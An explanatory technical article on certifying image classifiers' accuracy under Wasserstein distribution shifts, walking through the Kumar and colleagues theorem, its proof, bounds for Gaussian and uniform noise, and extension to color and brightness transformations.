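# Certified accuracy under Wasserstein distribution shifts by randomizing the input, with color, hue and brightness shifts in images

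## What does it mean to guarantee a classifier's accuracy when its images change?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Its developers measure its accuracy on test images whose labels they know, then use it on unlabeled images. The measured accuracy applies to these new images only if they resemble the test images. Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that a prediction, or an accuracy, will hold under any change to the images up to a stated size.

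Most robustness proofs apply to one image at a time. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) instead proves a limit on how much accuracy a classifier can lose when the whole distribution of images shifts. The limit holds for a classifier that receives each image after a random transformation.

Developers might certify a classifier on photographs shot in daylight, and a customer might then install it in a room with warm bulbs. If the camera fails to correct for the bulbs, the images take on an orange cast. A person could still label a chair easily, but nearly every number that enters the network has changed. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how such color errors affect accuracy. They took six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in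 1,000 classes, and recolored the validation images as if the camera's white balance had been set wrongly, which can happen without an attacker. Using five color temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin and two photo-finishing styles, they produced 491,010 images and kept the original labels. Every network lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. The networks are old and the color errors came from software, so the ten-point loss is not a forecast for a current model.

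### Accuracy is an average over a distribution

Write D for the data distribution, that is, the probability with which each pair of an image x and its correct label y turns up. Let h(x, y) be 1 if the classifier labels x correctly and 0 if it does not. The accuracy under D is the expectation

E over (x, y) drawn from D of h(x, y),

or in words, the average of h when D supplies the examples. A test set of 10,000 images, 9,000 of them correctly labeled by the classifier, gives an estimate of 90% for this average. Kumar and colleagues let h take any value between 0 and 1, so that it can also score partial success, such as the overlap between the region a model outlines and the true region.

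Under this definition, accuracy depends on both the network and the distribution of images. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daylight images and 75% of images in warm light. Its accuracy is 93% when there are nine daylight images for each warm one, but the same network is only 85% accurate when the two kinds are equally common.

D can include unnoticed details that affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) re-photographed printed images in a dark room under five intensities of studio light. With the camera on automatic exposure, accuracy averaged over 12 model configurations was 53.89% for small prints and 86.31% for larger prints of the same 20 images, under the same lights and at the same focal length. The sample is small, and the lamp stayed at 5,600 kelvin, so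 the experiment has no bearing on warm light. But it shows that a figure for "accuracy under dim light" can depend heavily on print size. A test under new conditions measures accuracy on only one new distribution, and the customer's room may well have another, so a guarantee has to cover a whole set of distributions at once.

The set here contains shifts from the distribution D to another, D̃, in which an example (x, y) becomes (x̃, y), so the image changes but the correct label stays the same. Kumar and colleagues call this a covariate shift. The orange cast on the chair is one such shift.

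### A budget for each image, or a budget on average

The usual way to limit such changes is to set the same maximum size, r, for every image. A per-image certificate guarantees that the prediction for a particular image stays the same under any change up to that size.

Changes in lighting do not stay within a fixed limit for each image. Kumar and colleagues point out that changes due to light and weather vary with time and place, and that an attacker may choose to alter some images more than others. They therefore limit the average size of the change to some number ε. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same paper, states that the bound applies to the average over the entire distribution and sets no hard limit for any single input.

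An average budget allows much larger changes to individual images than a fixed per-image budget does. With an average budget of ε = 1, a quarter of the images may change by 4 while the rest stay the same, or one image in a hundred may change by 100. Per-image certificates with r = 1 cover none of those altered images. The average budget also includes every shift the fixed budget allows, because if each image changes by at most 1, the average change is at most 1.

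A per-image certificate guarantees that the prediction for a specific image is stable, but that prediction may be wrong. A distribution-level guarantee sets a lower bound on the share of correct predictions without identifying which ones are correct, so it gives no assurance about an individual image, such as a particular patient's medical scan.

### Pairing two distributions

"The average size of the change" is clear if every daylight image has a known indoor version. Usually there are just two collections of unpaired photographs, so the phrase needs a definition.

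Four photographs are enough to show how it works. Describe each by a single number, its warmth, on an invented scale where larger means more orange. In daylight the four warmths are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each photograph turns up with probability 1/4. Indoors the warmths are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, again with probability 1/4 each. (The last photograph has the lamp above it.)

A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs the original points with the shifted ones while keeping both distributions intact. For finitely many points, as Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, set it out, a coupling is just a table of non-negative numbers. Here it has a row for each daylight photograph and a column for each indoor one, and every row and every column must add up to 1/4. Many tables qualify:

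- Pair the photographs in order of warmth, 0 with 0.5, 1 with 1.5, 2 with 2.5 and 3 with 5.5. The average distance between partners is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.
- Pair them in reverse, 0 with 5.5 and so on. The average is 2.5.
- Put 1/16 in every cell, so that each daylight photograph has an equal share in all four indoor ones. The average is 1.875.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any coupling can achieve:

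W(D, D̃) = minimum over couplings of the average of d(original, shifted),

where d is whatever distance one has chosen between single points. In the example it equals 1, because on a line, as Chewi and colleagues prove, no coupling beats pairing in order. The idea goes back to a memoir of 1781 in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least total effort. The probabilities are the sand.

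The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change over all couplings. If we know which indoor photograph belongs to which daylight one, that true pairing is itself a coupling, so the average change measured across its pairs is an upper bound on the distance.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. The indoor photographs lie exactly on the edge of the ball of radius 1, as do countless other distributions, some mild and some adversarial. A guarantee for the ball holds for every distribution in it. The meaning of a radius of 1 in a real image depends on d, which Kumar and colleagues define for colors by the amount of recoloring that turns one image into another.

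### Keeping the labels in place

So far the distance has ignored labels, but such a distance cannot limit how far accuracy falls. Suppose the four daylight photographs are unaltered but each has a wrong label. If d compares only images, this new distribution is at distance zero from the original, yet a classifier with 100% accuracy on the original has 0% on the new one.

Kumar and colleagues rule it out by measuring distance between labeled examples:

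d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = the distance between x₁ and x₂ if y₁ = y₂, and ∞ otherwise.

Any coupling that pairs a cat with a dog with positive probability now has an infinite average, so it cannot be the minimum if a finite alternative exists. Suppose the photographs at 0 and 1 show cats and those at 2 and 3 show dogs. Suppose also that indoors the cat from 1 lands on 2.5 and the dog from 2 lands on 1.5, with the other two as before. The indoor warmths are the same four numbers as before, but pairing the photographs in order of warmth would match a cat with a dog twice. Among couplings that pair cats only with cats and dogs only with dogs, the smallest average is (0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.25, so this shift lies outside the ball of radius 1.

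The rule also excludes changes in how common each label is, which users may not expect. If cats make up half of the daylight images and three quarters of the indoor ones, every coupling has to match at least a quarter of the probability across different labels, so the distance is infinite. No ball of finite radius contains such a shift, however little the colors change. A classifier moved from the street to an office will probably be given more images of chairs and fewer of trucks, and a guarantee stated for the ball does not cover that part of the change.

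### Why total variation is not enough

Statisticians have many other ways to compare distributions. Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, including the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. For distributions on finitely many points, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability at each point. It is also the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two paired points differ.

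The problem, as that last description shows, is that the measure depends on whether a point moved but not on how far. In the table below, the original warmths are always 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Shifted warmths | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.01, 1.01, 2.01, 3.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 1 | 10 |

The change in the second row is too small to see, but total variation is already at its maximum of 1, because the event "the warmth is a whole number" has probability 1 before the shift and 0 after it. Once two distributions have no points in common, total variation stays at 1, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the distance moved. Kumar and colleagues prefer Wasserstein distance for this reason, and they add that relative entropy, another common measure, becomes infinite in the same situation.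 They treat non-overlapping distributions as the defining case of a shift. This is a little strong, since the shift in the first row leaves three photographs unchanged, but it fairly describes a change of lighting, which leaves hardly any image identical.

Total variation has the advantage of bounding the change in accuracy for every classifier, with no assumptions. The examples that a classifier gets right form an event, so its accuracies under two distributions differ by at most the total variation between them. But when the total variation is 1, the bound is useless, because accuracy can never fall by more than 1 anyway.

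The Wasserstein distance has the opposite defect. Chewi and colleagues explain that a Wasserstein distance of at most ε limits the change in the average of any function whose value changes by no more than 1 per unit of distance. But a classifier's correctness jumps from 1 to 0 wherever its prediction changes from right to wrong. A classifier could be right at warmths 0, 1, 2 and 3 and wrong a hundredth of a step away from each, and then the shift in the second row would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 0%. The example is contrived, but real networks come close to it, because an attacker can usually find a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but still changes the predicted label.

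### Noise as a remedy, one image at a time

Randomness offers a way out, and researchers had used it for per-image certificates first. The standard reference is Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their procedure starts from any classifier, the base model, and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image. It asks the base model for a label, repeats this with fresh noise many times, and returns the label that comes up most often. If the winning label has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label at most p_B, the winner provably stays the same for all changes to the image smaller than

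R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues credit the technique to Lecuyer and colleagues, who derived a first guarantee from the mathematics of differential privacy, and to Li and colleagues, who improved it. Cohen and colleagues added the exact radius, which is the largest anyone can certify knowing only p_A and p_B. On ImageNet, 49% of test images got a correct label that provably held within radius 0.5, and 12% did within radius 3.

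Those radii are tiny compared with the changes that lighting causes. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A faint cast that alters every color value of a 224-by-224 image by 8 steps has a size of about 12, four times the largest radius in their results. Certificates of this type suit attacks meant to be invisible better than ordinary lighting changes, such as the cast from a warm bulb.

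*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses a trade-off in per-image smoothing. Weak noise gives good results at small radii and strong noise at large ones, so no single noise level does well at both. The system uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image, which adds about 60% more computation per prediction. The resulting guarantee still covers only a radius around one image.

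*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is easy to confuse with the work on the accuracy theorem, because it also certifies classifiers by randomizing the input, and Levine and Feizi co-authored both. But its Wasserstein distance compares two single images, measuring how far one would have to move brightness across the pixel grid to turn the first into the second. The attacker has a budget for each image, and each certificate covers one image. In the accuracy theorem, the distance compares whole distributions of images, and what moves is probability.

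Kumar and colleagues keep the random change to the input but drop the vote. Their randomized model draws one transformed copy of the image from a smoothing distribution and returns the base model's label for that copy. Near the edge of a class, it may label the same image differently on two tries. But if nearby images have largely overlapping smoothing distributions, the model's chance of being right changes only gradually as the image changes, so a bound on the Wasserstein distance can limit how much its accuracy changes.

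## Why does randomizing the input limit the loss of accuracy?

Write S(x) for the smoothing distribution of an image x, and x′ for a random copy from it. The randomized model's expected score on one example is

h̄(x, y) = E over x′ drawn from S(x) of h(x′, y).

When h measures accuracy, h̄(x, y) is the probability that the randomized model labels x correctly. This probability is an average over randomized copies of x, and two nearby images have nearly the same distribution of copies.

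The loss bound ψ puts a number on "nearly". It is a concave increasing function for which

TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(d(x₁, x₂))

holds for every two images, where TV stands for total variation. So if two images are a distance t apart, no event can differ in probability by more than ψ(t) between their two clouds. (The graph of a concave function bends downward or runs straight, so each further step adds no more than the step before.)

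Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues then states that, for every shifted distribution D̃ within Wasserstein distance ε of D,

|E over D of h̄ − E over D̃ of h̄| ≤ ψ(ε).

If a randomized model is right 90% of the time on D and ψ(ε) is 0.2, it is right at least 70% of the time on every distribution in the ball. A shift within the ball also cannot raise the accuracy by more than ψ(ε).

The theorem does not depend on the base model's architecture or training. It holds even if an attacker chooses D̃ with full knowledge of the network, as long as the model draws its noise afterwards. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) similarly explain that smoothing works in general because averaging over noise makes the smoothed function continuous, even if the base function is not.

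### The proof, pair by pair

Because the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, there is a coupling that pairs original examples with shifted ones at an average distance of at most ε. (If no coupling attains the minimum, one that comes arbitrarily close suffices.) The first members of the pairs follow D and the second members follow D̃, so the average of h̄ over the first members is the accuracy on D, and the average over the second members is the accuracy on D̃. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore the average of h̄(x₁, y₁) − h̄(x₂, y₂) over all pairs, which is at most the average of the absolute differences. This lets us bound the loss of accuracy by comparing the two images in each pair.

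The two examples in a pair have the same label with probability one, because examples with different labels are infinitely far apart and the average distance between paired examples is finite.

When the two images share a label y, their scores are averages of the same function, g(x′) = h(x′, y), over two different clouds. Let A be the set of copies that are more likely under S(x₁) than under S(x₂). Since g is between 0 and 1, its two averages differ most when g equals 1 everywhere in A and 0 everywhere else. The gap is then the probability of A under S(x₁) minus its probability under S(x₂), which is the total variation between the two clouds. So the pair's scores differ by at most TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)), which is at most ψ(d(x₁, x₂)). This bound could fail if the labels differed, because the model could be certain to be right on one image and wrong on the other even with identical clouds.

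At this point the bound is the average of ψ(distance) over all pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, by Jensen's inequality. The average distance is at most ε and ψ is increasing, so the bound is at most ψ(ε), which proves the theorem.

### Why ψ has to be concave

Only the step with Jensen's inequality uses concavity. The ICLR version of the paper calls ψ "convex" once, in the sentence that explains the intuition, but the definition and proof both use "concave". "Convex" is a slip, and the theorem would be false with it in place of "concave".

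A two-image example shows why ψ must be concave. Suppose the only two possible images are at distance 1 from each other and no noise is added. Total variation is 0 between an image and itself and 1 between the two images, so the convex function ψ(t) = t² fits both values. Now suppose every image in D is the first one, half of them change into the second, and the base model is right only on the first. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and the model loses 50 points of accuracy, but t² would allow a loss of only 25. The straight line ψ(t) = t, which counts as concave, also fits both values and gives the correct limit of 50.

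Because ψ is concave, the bound for a given average distance is also largest when every image moves equally far. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and an average distance of 1. If every image moves by 1, the average of ψ over the pairs is 0.383 (the formula is given below). If a quarter of the images move by 4 and the rest stay, it is 0.239. If one image in a hundred moves by 100 and the rest stay, it is 0.01, because an image can lower the accuracy by no more than its own share, however far it moves. The theorem therefore doesn't need to limit how far each image moves.

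### ψ for Gaussian and uniform noise

For Gaussian noise, S(x) is a normal distribution centered on x with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let two images be a distance r apart in the ℓ2 norm. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so we can rotate the axes until the images differ along one axis only, and all the other axes drop out of the comparison. What remains is two bell curves whose centers are r apart. They cross halfway between the centers, and each is the higher one on its own side. The event on which they differ most is thus "the copy falls on the first image's side of the midpoint", which has probability Φ(r/2σ) under one curve and Φ(−r/2σ) under the other. The difference gives

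ψ(ε) = Φ(ε/2σ) − Φ(−ε/2σ) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 = erf(ε/(2√2σ)).

The last form, with the error function erf, is the one that Kumar and colleagues use. The number of pixels appears nowhere in it, and only the ratio of ε to σ matters:

| ε/σ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ(ε) | 0.040 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.954 |

The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is about 0.4/σ, so an average change of a hundredth of σ can lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Doubling σ halves the ratio of the change to σ and so lowers ψ, but a base model usually makes more mistakes on noisier copies, so the accuracy from which ψ is subtracted also falls.

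Uniform noise is even simpler. Along one axis, let the noise be equally likely to take any value in an interval of width a. Shifting the interval by r leaves an overlap of a − r, so the total variation is r/a until the intervals separate, and 1 from then on. With several axes, the noise fills a cube. The overlapping fraction of two shifted cubes is the product of the overlaps along each axis, (1 − |r₁|/a)(1 − |r₂|/a) and so on, as long as no single shift exceeds a. This product is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the |rᵢ|/a, so

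ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1),

provided that d is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. If two axes each shift by 0.3a, the true total variation is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.6. If one axis takes the whole shift of 0.6a, the two agree. Kumar and colleagues make the same point when they note that, for a given ℓ1 norm, the cubes overlap least when the shift runs along one axis.

Along a single axis, uniform noise gives a somewhat better bound than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation when the shift is small. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the bounds are 0.144 and 0.197. This advantage disappears in pixel space because the bound for uniform noise depends on the ℓ1 norm of the change, while the bound for Gaussian noise depends on the ℓ2 norm. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, and changing them all by the same amount gives an ℓ1 norm 388 times as large as the ℓ2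 norm. Uniform noise suits transformations with very few parameters, such as changes in brightness and saturation.

### From a Wasserstein bound to a total variation bound

Total variation distance limits the change in accuracy for every classifier, but this limit is useless once every image has moved a little. The Wasserstein distance stays small under such a shift, but it doesn't by itself limit the change in accuracy for every classifier. Adding noise to the images ensures that a small Wasserstein distance between the original distributions gives a small total variation distance between the noisy ones, which limits the loss of accuracy.

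Let D_S be the distribution of noisy examples: draw (x, y) from D, then replace x with a copy from S(x). The accuracy of the randomized model on D is the ordinary accuracy of the base model on D_S. Theorem 1 holds for every score h between 0 and 1, including the score that equals 1 on one chosen event and 0 elsewhere. Put into the theorem one event after another, and it becomes

TV(D_S, D̃_S) ≤ ψ(ε).

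This inequality also implies the theorem, so the two are equivalent. The noise turns a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the clean distributions into a bound on the total variation distance between the noisy ones.

If we move each of the photographs with warmths 0, 1, 2 and 3 by 0.01, the total variation jumps from 0 to 1. If we add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the warmths before and after the move, the total variation is at most ψ(0.01), or 0.004. But if we move each photograph by 10, the bound is above 0.99999, so noise of this strength no longer helps.

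The same limit applies to region overlap and every other score between 0 and 1. A loss function that ranges from 0 to 100 can change by at most 100 · ψ(ε).

The theorem limits how much a shift can change accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy is high to begin with. The contrived classifier described earlier is right at the four original warmths and wrong a hundredth of a step away. Adding noise to its input makes its accuracy stable, because it is then almost always wrong both before and after the shift. The guarantee is useful only if the base model does well on noisy copies, which it has to learn in training.

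### The same step in information theory

Information theorists had this argument years earlier. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, studied a message that passes through a long chain of relays, each of which receives a noisy signal and sends it on. They wanted to know how much of the message survives. Along the way they proved that if P and Q are any two distributions on the line, and Z is independent noise with a symmetric density that does not increase away from zero, then

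TV(P + noise, Q + noise) ≤ probability that |Z| ≤ W(P, Q)/2.

For Gaussian noise, the right-hand side is 2Φ(W/2σ) − 1, which equals ψ. The proof also takes the same steps: pairing the points with a coupling, bounding each pair by its total variation, and applying Jensen's inequality. The formula for the total variation between two shifted Gaussians holds in any number of dimensions, so for Gaussian noise the argument extends from the line to images without change.

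Kumar and colleagues do not cite this work. They add the distance that keeps labels fixed, smoothing by transformations as well as by added noise, and the use of the inequality as a certificate for a classifier. The core mathematics is older than their paper, and the fact that two groups reached it for unrelated purposes is some reassurance that it is correct.

The choice between a budget per image and an average budget has a counterpart in the relay problem. If no relay can ever exceed a fixed power, the surviving information shrinks exponentially with the number of relays. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the decay can be far slower if only the average power is limited, because a relay can stay silent most of the time and occasionally send a signal so strong that the noise hardly matters. Similarly, an average budget allows a few images to shift so far that the noise cannot hide the change.

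Kumar and colleagues remark that a suitable ψ always exists, because total variation never exceeds 1. However, the constant function ψ = 1 also qualifies, and it guarantees nothing. Polyanskiy and Wu show which added noise on the line can work. The total variation caused by a tiny shift tends to zero only if the noise has a density, meaning that it is spread over a continuous range. Noise that adds −1, 0 or 1 to a warmth does not work, because after a shift of 0.01 the noisy values before and after have no point in common. Even if the noise has a density, its total variation may not grow in a concave way, for example if the density has several peaks. They then use the smallest concave function that lies above the true curve, and the proof still holds.

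They applied the inequality to sums of random variables. If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, count heads as 1 and tails as −1, and divide the sum by 100, the result is approximately normal. Yet its total variation distance from a normal distribution is 1, because it takes only separate values. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to both reduces that distance to at most about 0.012, by the inequality. A companion paper, *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015), gives similar results for entropy and relative entropy. These can also jump when a distribution barely moves, and adding Gaussian noise again limits the change in terms of a Wasserstein distance, here the version that averages squared distances.

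Other papers use a looser, linear form of the inequality. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) uses Chae and Walker's lemma that, for any noise density, the total variation after smoothing is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (2024) also contains a linear bound. For Gaussian noise, Chae and Walker's bound is about 0.4 · ε/σ, which is the tangent to ψ at zero. The line and the curve differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point at ε = 0.5σ, but at ε = 2σ the line gives 0.80 and the curve 0.68. Beyond about 2.5σ the line exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation, so it gives no guarantee.

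### How much does the bound give away?

Each inequality in the proof can make the bound looser, as the four photographs show. If the two cats move from 0 and 1 to 0.5 and 2.5, and the two dogs from 2 and 3 to 1.5 and 5.5, the Wasserstein distance is 1.25. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the theorem limits the change in accuracy to 0.468. Averaging ψ over the four pairs, without applying Jensen's inequality, gives a limit of 0.433. The exact total variation between the noisy distributions is 0.385, because noisy copies of one cat can match noisy copies of the other. The gap between the last two figures is probably small for real photographs, since two different photographs usually lie much farther apart in pixel space than the size of any noise a classifier can tolerate.

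For Gaussian noise, no smaller function of ε alone can replace ψ. Suppose the base model is right on one side of a flat boundary and wrong on the other, and every image lies on the correct side at distance ε/2 from the boundary. A noisy copy of an image stays on the correct side with probability Φ(ε/2σ). If a shift moves every image by ε straight toward the boundary, each ends up ε/2 past it, where the probability of a correct label is 1 − Φ(ε/2σ). Accuracy therefore falls by 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which equals the theorem's bound.

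This worst case requires a particular starting accuracy. At ε = 0.5σ, the accuracy falls from 0.599 to 0.401. A model worth certifying starts higher and might lose less. For an average accuracy of 0.90 at the same ε, the theorem guarantees 0.90 − 0.197 = 0.703.

For a single image there is a sharper formula. If noisy copies of it get a correct label with probability p, then after any change of size r the probability is still at least

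Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The formula comes from Cohen and colleagues' proof of their certified radius. They asked which base model, among all those that are right with probability p on copies of the original image, does worst on copies of the changed one. The worst model again has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) extends the result to any score between 0 and 1 by showing that Φ⁻¹(h̄) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives the same result for σ = 1.

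A change of size r causes the largest loss when p = Φ(r/2σ), and that loss is ψ(r). ψ is therefore the tightest bound that holds without knowing p. Total variation is the largest gap in probability over all events, and for an image with p = 0.9 the event that matters is usually a different one with a smaller gap. Rose and Oprea point to the hockey-stick divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation and yields tight certificates.

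The table applies the sharper formula to several models, all with an average accuracy of 0.90 (0.899 in the last row). The final column gives the lowest accuracy that a shift can cause, except in the first row, where it gives the theorem's guarantee.

| Probability of a correct label | Limit on the change | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| unknown for each image | 0.5σ on average | 0.703 |
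| 0.75 for 40% of images, 1 for the rest | 0.5σ on average | 0.713 |
| 0.9 for every image | 0.5σ on average | 0.734 |
| 0.9 for every image | 0.5σ for each image | 0.783 |
| 0.999 for 90% of images, 0 for the rest | 0.5σ on average | 0.796 |

In the second row, the shift does not move the 60% of images that lie deep inside the correct region, where noise almost never carries a copy across the boundary. The other 40% can then move by 1.25σ each, which lowers their probability of a correct label from 0.75 to 0.282. Since such a model can exist, no theorem that uses only the average accuracy and ε could guarantee an accuracy above 0.713 here. For Gaussian noise at these values, a better proof could improve on the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues by at most one percentage point.

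The two rows in which every image has probability 0.9 differ only in whether the budget of 0.5σ limits each image's movement or the average movement. If each image moves 0.5σ toward the boundary, accuracy drops to 0.783. The first half σ of movement lowers an image's probability by 0.117, the next by 0.172 and the third by 0.197, so a shift with the same average lowers accuracy more if it concentrates on fewer images. The worst such shift leaves about 73% of the images unchanged and moves the others by nearly 1.9σ, which lowers accuracy to 0.734. Guaranteeing 0.783 therefore requires that no single image moves by more than 0.5σ, even if every image's probability is known.

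The gain from knowing the probabilities would depend on how they are spread across the images. If many images are near the boundary, as in the second row, the gain over the theorem is one point. If the model is nearly always right on most images and always wrong on the rest, the gain is more than nine points, because a shift must move an image by more than 4σ to spoil it efficiently. To find out which case applies, a developer would have to run the base model on many noisy copies of every test image, whereas measuring the average accuracy takes only one copy of each.

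Even then, the probabilities would not protect any particular image, because an average budget sets no limit on how far one image can move.

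## How does the guarantee carry over from added noise to image transformations?

Lighting changes are far too large in pixel distance for the per-image certificates described earlier, and also for the accuracy theorem if the model adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. In *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues consider a brightness increase of 10%, which adds 0.1 to every value of an ImageNet image on a scale from 0 to 1. They put the ℓ2 distance between the two images at about 38.7. To keep the possible loss of accuracy below 20 points, the noise level σ would have to be about 77 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize anything under that much noise.

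The brightness shift, however, adds the same number, 0.1, to every value of the image. If the randomized model also adds a single random number to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the total change in brightness centers on 0.1 for the shifted image instead of 0. The two centers are half a standard deviation apart, which gives a bound of 0.197. This noise is as strong as the unusable pixel noise along the one direction in which the shift moves the image, but it adds nothing in the other 150,527 directions.

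### Parameters that add up

A parameterized transformation is a function T(x, θ) that takes an image x and a list of numbers θ, and returns another image. Kumar and colleagues require two properties:

T(x, 0) = x,

T(T(x, θ₁), θ₂) = T(x, θ₁ + θ₂).

The second property is additive composability. Adding a constant to every pixel value satisfies this property, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Adding a separate number to each pixel value also satisfies it, so ordinary pixel noise is a special case.

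Composability can depend on how the parameter is written. Doubling the red values and then tripling them multiplies them by six, so the parameters add only if they are the logarithms of the multipliers. This is why Kumar and colleagues put the parameters of their color transformation in exponents. *TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing), by Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), gives Gaussian blur as another example. Blurring with radius 3 and then radius 4 equals blurring once with radius 5, so the parameter that adds is the squared radius (9 + 16 = 25).

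If θ can be negative, composability also makes the transformation reversible, because applying θ and then −θ gives T(x, 0) = x. The transformation therefore cannot lose information. Blur loses detail, but its parameter is never negative, so composability does not require it to be reversible.

The transformation distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter that turns one into the other:

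d_T(x₁, x₂) = min ‖θ‖ over all θ with T(x₁, θ) = x₂, and ∞ if there is no such θ.

Here ‖θ‖ is any norm on the parameters, such as Euclidean length. The definition takes a minimum because several parameters may have the same effect. For example, rotating an image by 370 degrees is the same as rotating it by 10. The requirement T(x, 0) = x puts every image at distance 0 from itself. Without it, the original distribution might not belong to the Wasserstein ball centered on it.

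### The proof of Lemma 1

The randomized model now draws noise δ from a distribution Q₀ on the parameters and passes T(x, δ) to the base model, so the smoothing distribution S(x) is the distribution of T(x, δ). Write Q_θ for the distribution of θ + δ, and let ψ be a concave increasing function with TV(Q₀, Q_θ) ≤ ψ(‖θ‖) for every θ. For Gaussian and uniform noise, the earlier formulas for ψ still apply, with parameters in place of pixel values. Lemma 1 of Kumar and colleagues is that, for any two images at a finite distance,

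TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(d_T(x₁, x₂)).

The proof takes five steps.

1. Let θ be the smallest parameter that turns x₁ into x₂. Then x₂ = T(x₁, θ), and ‖θ‖ is the distance between the images.
2. A random copy of x₂ is T(x₂, δ), which equals T(T(x₁, θ), δ). This only substitutes for x₂.
3. By additive composability, T(T(x₁, θ), δ) = T(x₁, θ + δ). A random copy of x₂ is therefore also a random copy of x₁, except that the noise centers on θ instead of 0.
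4. Take any set A of images, and let B be the set of parameters η for which T(x₁, η) lies in A. A copy of x₁ lands in A exactly when δ lies in B, and a copy of x₂ does so exactly when θ + δ lies in B. The two probabilities differ by at most TV(Q₀, Q_θ).
5. This is at most ψ(‖θ‖), which is ψ(d_T(x₁, x₂)).

The guarantee depends on composability, which the argument uses only in step 3. As the noise varies, the copies of x₁ trace out a curve in the space of all images (or a surface, if θ has several components). Step 3 uses composability to put the copies of x₂ on the same curve. Without composability, they could lie on a separate curve. If the two curves never meet, the total variation between the two distributions of copies is 1, however close the curves are.

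Lemma 1 gives the ψ used in Theorem 1. Pairs at an infinite distance don't invalidate the guarantee, for the same reason that pairs with different labels don't. The noise now has only as many dimensions as θ.

### Which shifts lie in the ball

To construct a shift that the guarantee covers, take each example, choose a parameter for its image, apply T and keep the label. The choice may depend on the image, the label, the network or chance, as long as the average size of the parameters is at most ε. Conversely, every distribution in the ball arises this way, because a finite average distance requires that T link the two images in almost every pair. (If no coupling attains the minimum, the average size may exceed ε by an arbitrarily small amount.)

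The Wasserstein ball contains only shifts that the chosen transformation can produce. Suppose the transformation is a change of brightness, and one pixel of the camera's sensor sticks at white. Changing the brightness cannot reproduce this defect, so the damaged image is infinitely far from the original. Even if the defect appears in only one image out of a thousand, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

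The proof of the theorem gives a stronger bound for rare defects than the theorem states. A pair of images outside the family can lower accuracy by at most its share of the probability. So if a fraction p of the images changes arbitrarily and the others shift by ε on average, accuracy falls by at most p + (1 − p)ψ(ε). For example, damage to one image in a thousand lowers accuracy by at most an extra 0.1 percentage points.

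In real photographs, sensor noise is different in every exposure, so two photographs of the same chair in the same light already differ by a change outside the family. Shadows, reflections and a second lamp on one side of the room also change an image in ways that no single recoloring can reproduce. As a result, p is close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

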